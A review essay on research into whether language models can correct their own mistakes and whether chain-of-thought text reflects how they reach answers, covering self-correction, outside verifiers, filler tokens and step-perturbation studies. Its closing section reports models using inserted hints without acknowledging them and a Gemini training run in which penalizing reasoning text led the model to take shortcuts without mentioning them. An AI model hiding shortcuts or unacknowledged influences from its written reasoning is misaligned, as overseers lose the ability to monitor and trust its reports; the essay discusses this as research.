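With labels, the rate at which the model spoils right answers, s, is zero, so accuracy can't fall. Without them, a model that starts at 80% has to correct wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones to gain accuracy. At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5% on GSM8K, the ratio must exceed 21. A good model can therefore lose accuracy on review even if it has some ability to tell right answers from wrong.

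Labels help most on multiple-choice questions. CommonsenseQA offers five options, so four remain after a wrong answer. Random guessing among them, without repeats, would find the right one within two tries half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% when it reviewed its answers with labels.

Huang and colleagues found two other unfair comparisons. One involved multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticize one another's answers. They ran three copies of GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test set, where a single response scored 76.7%. Debate scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine. Taking a vote among independent responses scored 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine, so the criticism gave no benefit over drawing the same number of samples and voting.

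The other involved weak first prompts. In an earlier test, models had to write text that used 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt clearly asked for all of them. When Huang's team put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

### Neutral prompts

A prompt that tells a model to find problems implies that there are some. In *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues argued that this bias and random sampling had caused the losses. They removed words such as "problems", "correct" and "incorrect" from the prompts and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero.

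Their results support the point about wording. GPT-4's average score over six benchmarks fell from 89.1% to 80.5% with Huang's prompts but rose to 89.7% with the neutral ones. GPT-3.5's average fell from 74.8% to 69.1% with Huang's prompts but rose to 75.9% with the neutral ones. Randomness is a weaker explanation, because Huang's team had already seen losses with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at zero temperature.

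The restored ability is small, however. It adds about one point for three calls to the model, while a vote among three samples had raised GPT-3.5 by nearly six points on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues had also tried a fairly neutral prompt, which asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain. That brought its GSM8K score to within half a point of the original but not above it, so neutral wording mostly keeps self-correction from lowering accuracy.

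### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Self-correction requires a model both to find a mistake and to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were in the four tasks they marked. GPT-4, the best model tested, was right for only 52.9% of the chains, including those where it had to recognize that there was no mistake.

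The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of the error. The model went back to the faulty step, sampled a different one and continued from there. Depending on the task, this repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the model went back to a random step. Knowing the location clearly helped, though "correct" slightly overstates what the model did, since it only had to try a different step there.

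Finding errors remained hard for later models. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to locate the first error in a student's solution even when given a correct solution.

### Outside verifiers

Kambhampati's group reached a similar conclusion using problems that a short program can check. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) let GPT-4 propose a solution, criticize it and try again, for up to 15 rounds. They then replaced GPT-4's criticism with a verifier, a program that reliably recognizes a correct solution. They used the two versions of Blocksworld, the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, in which no two connected points may share a colour. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems that GPT-4 solved in each domain.

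| Domain | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Verifier answers only "wrong" | Verifier names first error | 15 fresh attempts with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Checking a colouring is much easier than finding one, because it only requires looking at each connection in turn. Yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings it reviewed. Kambhampati argues that a problem's difficulty has little effect on a system that retrieves likely text instead of computing an answer.

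Blocksworld fits this account less well. GPT-4's own criticism raised its score there from 40% to 55%. Stechly and colleagues wrote that the amount of feedback made very little difference, which holds for the other three domains, but in Blocksworld naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above what 15 fresh attempts achieved. In that domain, GPT-4 could evidently use information about a mistake, much as PaLM 2 could in Tyen's experiment.

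In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) based a design on these findings. A language model proposes a plan, and outside verifiers check whether it is correct. If the plan fails, the system sends the verifiers' objections back to the model for another attempt. The model can also translate plans into the formats the verifiers need and help experts write the rules the verifiers apply.

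The system outputs a plan only after it passes every correctness check, so users can trust the plan as far as they trust the verifiers. But the model may never propose a plan that passes. Within 15 rounds, the system solved 82% of Blocksworld problems but only about 10% of the disguised ones, for which GPT-4 rarely proposed anything plausible. Someone also has to build the verifiers, which may take substantial work for problems other than puzzles.

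A survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no major work in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks under fair conditions. The exceptions were tasks with answers that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after large-scale training.

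### Training models to correct themselves

The word "yet" in the title of Huang's paper was justified. A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, reported substantial gains from SCoRe, a Google DeepMind method. Before training, their Gemini model solved 52.6% of problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, on its first attempt and 41.4% on its second. On the second attempt, it corrected wrong answers to 4.6% of all the problems and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

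Fine-tuning the model on examples of successful corrections worked badly. One version still changed many right answers to wrong ones, and others learned to change little or nothing. SCoRe instead trains the model on its own attempts as it makes them. The first stage rewards good second answers while keeping the first answers close to the original model's. The second stage rewards good answers on both attempts and adds a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. During training, a program checks the answers against the correct ones, but the model gets no such help when it is tested.

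Before training, the model's second attempt was 11.2 points worse than its first; afterward, it was 4.4 points better. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a gain of 15.6 points. Nearly all of it came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after. SCoRe fixed the fault that Huang's team had called fundamental, but the share of problems where the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

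Reasoning models take such training further. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning to recognize its mistakes and try other strategies as it writes, without a separate request to review. The tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 therefore can't show what these models can do. Kambhampati allowed for this in 2024, when he wrote that models might learn to criticize usefully if their training included "corrections data". His broader claim in the same paper, that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification", has held up less well, given how well Gemini 3.1 Pro later planned without outside help. Its scores don't distinguish mistakes it caught from mistakes it never made, and a "wait" in its text doesn't prove that it checked anything.

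Zhou has come close to Kambhampati's position on verifiers. In his 2025 Stanford lecture, he called a reliable verifier the most crucial element of reinforcement learning. The two men disagree mainly about when to use one. Kambhampati wants verifiers to check every plan before anyone acts on it, whereas the training Zhou described uses them only before the model is released. Zhou's approach takes less computation to run and has produced much stronger models, but it can't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. Both approaches work best in areas such as mathematics, programming and planning, where a program can recognize a correct answer, and neither can check an essay as reliably.

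## Whether the written steps are the model's reasoning

A verifier checks only the answer, not the text before it. That text may be how the model worked out the answer, or it may only resemble the working that usually precedes such answers. Zhou's definition of reasoning as the intermediate tokens doesn't settle this question. Writing the tokens could help a model compute an answer even if they describe little of the computation, so evidence that they help is not enough to show that they describe it.

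### Why writing adds computing power

Zhou's theoretical argument comes from *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with three researchers based at Stanford. Modern language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens at once, so the number of layers limits how many operations in a row can each use the result of the one before in a single pass. Each token the model writes joins the input for the next pass, which starts again at the first layer, so the model can carry a result forward and build on it.

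The theorem measures a problem by the size of the circuit that solves it. A Boolean circuit consists of gates, each of which computes AND, OR or NOT from earlier true-or-false values. If a circuit with T gates can solve a problem, then a transformer with a constant number of layers can solve it by writing on the order of T tokens. In the paper's notation, for an input of length n,

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1].

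The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve. The right side is the set of problems that transformers can solve with about T(n) intermediate tokens. The other two terms mean that the list of numbers representing each token grows with the logarithm of n, and the precision of those numbers stays constant.

The transformer in the proof writes the value of one gate at a time. Each position in the text encodes which gate comes next and which earlier values are its inputs. The transformer looks up those values, computes the gate and writes the result. For a circuit that computes "x₂ and not x₁", with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it would write 1 for "not x₁" and then 1 for the final answer.

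One of the paper's test problems resembles a shell game with five cups. Each move rearranges the cups, and the model has to work out the arrangement after a long series of moves. Small transformers that had to answer directly mostly scored about 20%, no better than picking one of five at random. Those that wrote the arrangement after every move did well. Li and colleagues also trained transformers to predict the same arrangements without writing them down and reading them back. These did worse than the ones that wrote each step, so the benefit did not come only from the extra information in training.

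In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a chain of thought adds little computational power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and more if it grows in proportion to the input. The measured benefits also fit this account. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, an analysis of more than 100 papers, found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, chains of thought made almost no difference unless the question or response contained an equals sign.

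In his 2025 Stanford slides, Zhou summarized the theorem as covering "constant-size transformers". This slightly overstates the result, since the token representations grow and the theorem allows different weights for every input length. More importantly, the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. Training may never produce them, as researchers cautioned in Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*.

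The theorem also gives no reason to expect the steps to be in readable English. The tokens in the proof are ones and zeros, which mean nothing to a reader without the circuit diagram. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes that the tokens in real models similarly carry the state of a computation from one pass to the next, and that their English meaning is a poor guide to what they do.

### Dots instead of steps

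In 2022, Wei and colleagues prompted models to write as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. The dots didn't help, and the team concluded that extra computation alone was not the reason for chain of thought's success. Li and colleagues explain the result by noting that a row of identical dots can't record the value of a gate.

Two years later, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) of New York University got a different result in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They trained a small transformer with 34 million parameters to detect whether any three items in a list sum to zero when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. The items 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in zero. On lists of 12 items, the model scored 100% when it had dots before its answer, while a model trained to answer immediately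 scored 66%, close to guessing on that data.

The dots helped because each one gave the network another position in which to compute. A list of 12 items contains 66 pairs, and the network can add a different pair at each dot simultaneously, then look for a third item that completes a sum. No step depends on a long series of earlier results. Dots can't help in the same way with the cups, because each arrangement depends on the previous one, which a dot doesn't record.

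The model also had to learn how to use the dots. Half its training examples contained worked steps that split the problem into independent sums. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, or on dots combined with steps that depended on one another, the dots did not help. The models of 2022 had no such training and were tested on word problems whose steps largely depend on one another, so the two results are compatible.

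Later models can use filler without special training by the experimenter. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had models answer competition problems without written steps. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% when the numbers 1 to 300 followed the problem in the prompt. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gained nothing from filler, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 53% to 32% with it. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports gains for some open-weight models too, but only when the filler came between the question and the answer.

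So a model can do useful work that its visible text doesn't show, but the gain here was modest. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score by about six percentage points, compared with 45 points when it could write out its reasoning, which brought its score on the same competition problems to 91%.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect dots to fall short on some problems. One is parity, or whether a count is even or odd, which the 2022 coin-flip task tests. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that an idealized transformer can solve parity with a number of explicit steps proportional to the input's length, but that the number of dots it would need grows faster than any polynomial. The result depends on the idealization, since Li and colleagues found that ordinary one-layer transformers could learn parity without any steps.

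### Search records from the wrong maze

Kambhampati's group tested more directly whether the meaning of the steps matters by training models on steps from a different problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, which a standard search algorithm called A* can solve. The chain of thought was the algorithm's trace, a record of the squares it considers. A program could check every line of a trace, which nobody can do for pages of ordinary English.

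The team trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. One model trained on only the solutions, another on each solution with its correct trace, and a third on each solution with a trace from a different maze. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 new mazes of each type that each model solved. The types differ in how a program generated the mazes.

| Training data | Same type as training | Kruskal mazes | Depth-first mazes | Cave-like mazes |
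|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct ones. In a second set of models, trained on more open mazes, the model trained on swapped traces scored 89.1% on the type of maze used in training, while the one trained on correct traces scored 56.2%. This is strong evidence that intermediate tokens can help even when their apparent meaning is unrelated to the problem.

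The result is weaker evidence that correct traces do nothing. The model trained on correct traces may use them to reach its answers, while the other model treats its traces as filler. To find out, the team would have had to alter the correct-trace model's text during a test and see whether its answer changed. Another of the group's results suggests that content did matter. Accuracy fell when the team swapped only some of the training traces, and it recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. A few wrong traces should not have hurt a model that had always ignored the content, though Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that models need consistency rather than meaning.

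They also report that correct answers often followed invalid traces in a separate test on mazes that needed longer traces than any in training. There, 51.8% of the first model's correct solutions came with a valid trace, compared with 97.7% on familiar mazes. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only solutions raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of the open mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the validity of its traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model in the table, validity stayed near 98% after reinforcement learning.

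None of these models had learned English or much else, so the results may not carry over to large reasoning models. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, but it is still small by current standards. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that failures of small open models may not apply to the latest commercial ones. The experiments with dots are a partial precedent for results carrying over, since an ability first shown in a tiny model later appeared in some of the largest. Experiments on small models can show that a transformer is able to do something, but not how often large models do it.

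### Steps that barely affect the answer

Researchers can measure the effect of individual steps in larger models by changing them. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, took finished chains of thought and slightly altered the numbers in one step. They then made the model answer immediately after that step and checked how much its confidence in the original final answer had changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The score for a step is the average of the two changes:

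score = ½(|p(C, s) − p(C, s′)| + |p(C′, s) − p(C′, s′)|).

Here s is the step, C is the text before it, a prime marks an altered version, and p is the probability of the original answer. Altering the earlier text matters because a step may look unnecessary only because other steps contain the same information.

The team counted a step as "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less, meaning the change moved the probability by no more than half a percentage point on average. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These figures come from a later revision of the paper, which covers newer models. In some of the decorative steps, the model appeared to check its own work.

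When the team deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and prompted the model again, accuracy barely fell. When they deleted the highest-scoring steps, accuracy dropped quickly. So much of the text in the chains was padding, but the answers depended on part of it.

The measure probably overstates how much of the chain is padding. The model has to answer immediately after the altered step, but an early step may contribute by shaping later ones. The model might be unable to answer at that point with or without the change, so the step would score near zero even if the rest of the solution depended on it. Deleting the step from a finished chain would not reveal this dependence either, because later steps may already contain its result.

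A training experiment avoids part of this problem. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Nemotron model on shortened chains, after which it wrote 488 tokens per competition problem instead of 732 and still scored 88%. They call this a 66% reduction, but the new length is two-thirds of the old one. The model could therefore do without at least a third of the tokens it had been writing.

### Kambhampati's case against "thinking"

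Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) drew these and similar findings together in a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* They argue that calling intermediate tokens "thoughts" is wishful, has little evidence behind it, gives users false confidence and leads researchers in unproductive directions. They say their main argument is about whether the prompt and the tokens lead to the solution in any logically interpretable way, not whether models reason like humans, which is hard to pin down.

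One example they criticize is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in its R1 model, which wrote "aha" partway through a problem as though it had suddenly realized something. They object that a model has no internal state for the word to describe, and that its next pass differs only in having one more token in its input. This is a good reason not to treat "aha" as a report of a feeling, but it doesn't show that a token is unimportant, since Li's theorem depends on single tokens carrying results from one pass to the next.

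Their best practical argument comes from an experiment with people who could not check a model's answers themselves. Seeing the model's intermediate tokens, or a summary of them, made participants trust its answers more, whether or not the answers were right. The group therefore recommends judging a solution by verifying it, not by reading the text before it. They also think developers should let models write whatever intermediate text helps, even if nobody can read it. They note that R1's accuracy fell when DeepSeek trained it to stop mixing English and Chinese.

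To explain why the tokens help at all, the group suggests treating them as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a task T, a model M and added text A, the text helps if

P(M(T + A) solves T) > P(M(T) solves T).

This condition doesn't require A to make sense to a person. But it would also hold if A were a sound partial solution that the model then used, so it doesn't distinguish Kambhampati's account from ordinary reasoning.

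His more specific hypothesis extends his older idea of approximate retrieval to reasoning models. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, he compared the tokens to words that people mumble to jog their memory. Under this hypothesis, the tokens add text to the model's context that makes a correct answer more likely to come next, and the model combines pieces of reasoning like those in its training data. This would explain why irrelevant traces can work, and why models have improved fastest in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

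Kambhampati also told the magazine that he doubts a model would describe its reasoning before giving a solution, because that is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution". For some problems, guessing is harder. In the cup experiment, the transformers could not guess the answer, but writing out each arrangement made the task manageable. Retrieval does not easily explain their success either, since the number of possible series of moves soon exceeds anything a model could have seen. These transformers had practised on huge numbers of correct chains, as Kambhampati could point out, but they had learned to calculate the next arrangement.

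### What a new proof can show

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects this line of criticism. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told Quanta Magazine, referring to the OpenAI model that solved the unit distance problem in May 2026. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model disproved a limit that Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

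The result rules out a crude version of retrieval, in which the model repeats a stored solution, because the problem had no existing solution. It also shows that the model could produce a long argument whose steps follow from one another, since a proof, unlike a multiple-choice answer, counts only if its steps are right. Kambhampati doesn't dispute the achievement and told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times". His hypothesis allows a model to combine familiar pieces in new ways, but the more original those combinations can be, the less the hypothesis differs from saying that the model reasons.

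A reader can check every line of a correct proof without learning how its author found it, though, because mathematicians usually leave out their false starts when they publish. Similarly, the model's proof can be sound even if much of the text before it was padding or some of the important work never appeared in the text.

Bubeck said that OpenAI had released the chain of thought and that anyone could "go and look at it". According to Quanta Magazine, the company released a rewritten summary, which two human experts had produced with Codex, another OpenAI model. The summary may be accurate, but outsiders can't use it to test whether the original text guided the model to the proof. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep the raw chains of their reasoning models private, so Bubeck's claim about how the model reasons is much harder to check than the proof.

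### The "interpretable window"

In their 2022 paper, Wei, Chi and their colleagues listed readability among the method's attractions, writing that a chain of thought offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". They added that the text suggests how the model "might have arrived" at an answer, but that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question.

The claim holds up reasonably well for its original purpose, which was finding where a solution went wrong. A reader can see that a model wrote 2 × 9 = 26 and correct it. It is much less safe to assume that the text contains everything that influenced the answer. Zhao and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models relied on hints that researchers had inserted into questions, without acknowledging it. Reinforcement learning may not fix this, because it usually rewards the answer regardless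 of the written steps. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains.

Training can also make the written steps less informative. In its October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a training run in which it had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

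This result is awkward for both sides. After the penalty, anyone who relied on the text would have thought the model was behaving better than it was. But the text had revealed real shortcuts before the penalty, which would be a strange coincidence if its meaning had nothing to do with what the model was doing. Google cited the episode in explaining why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.
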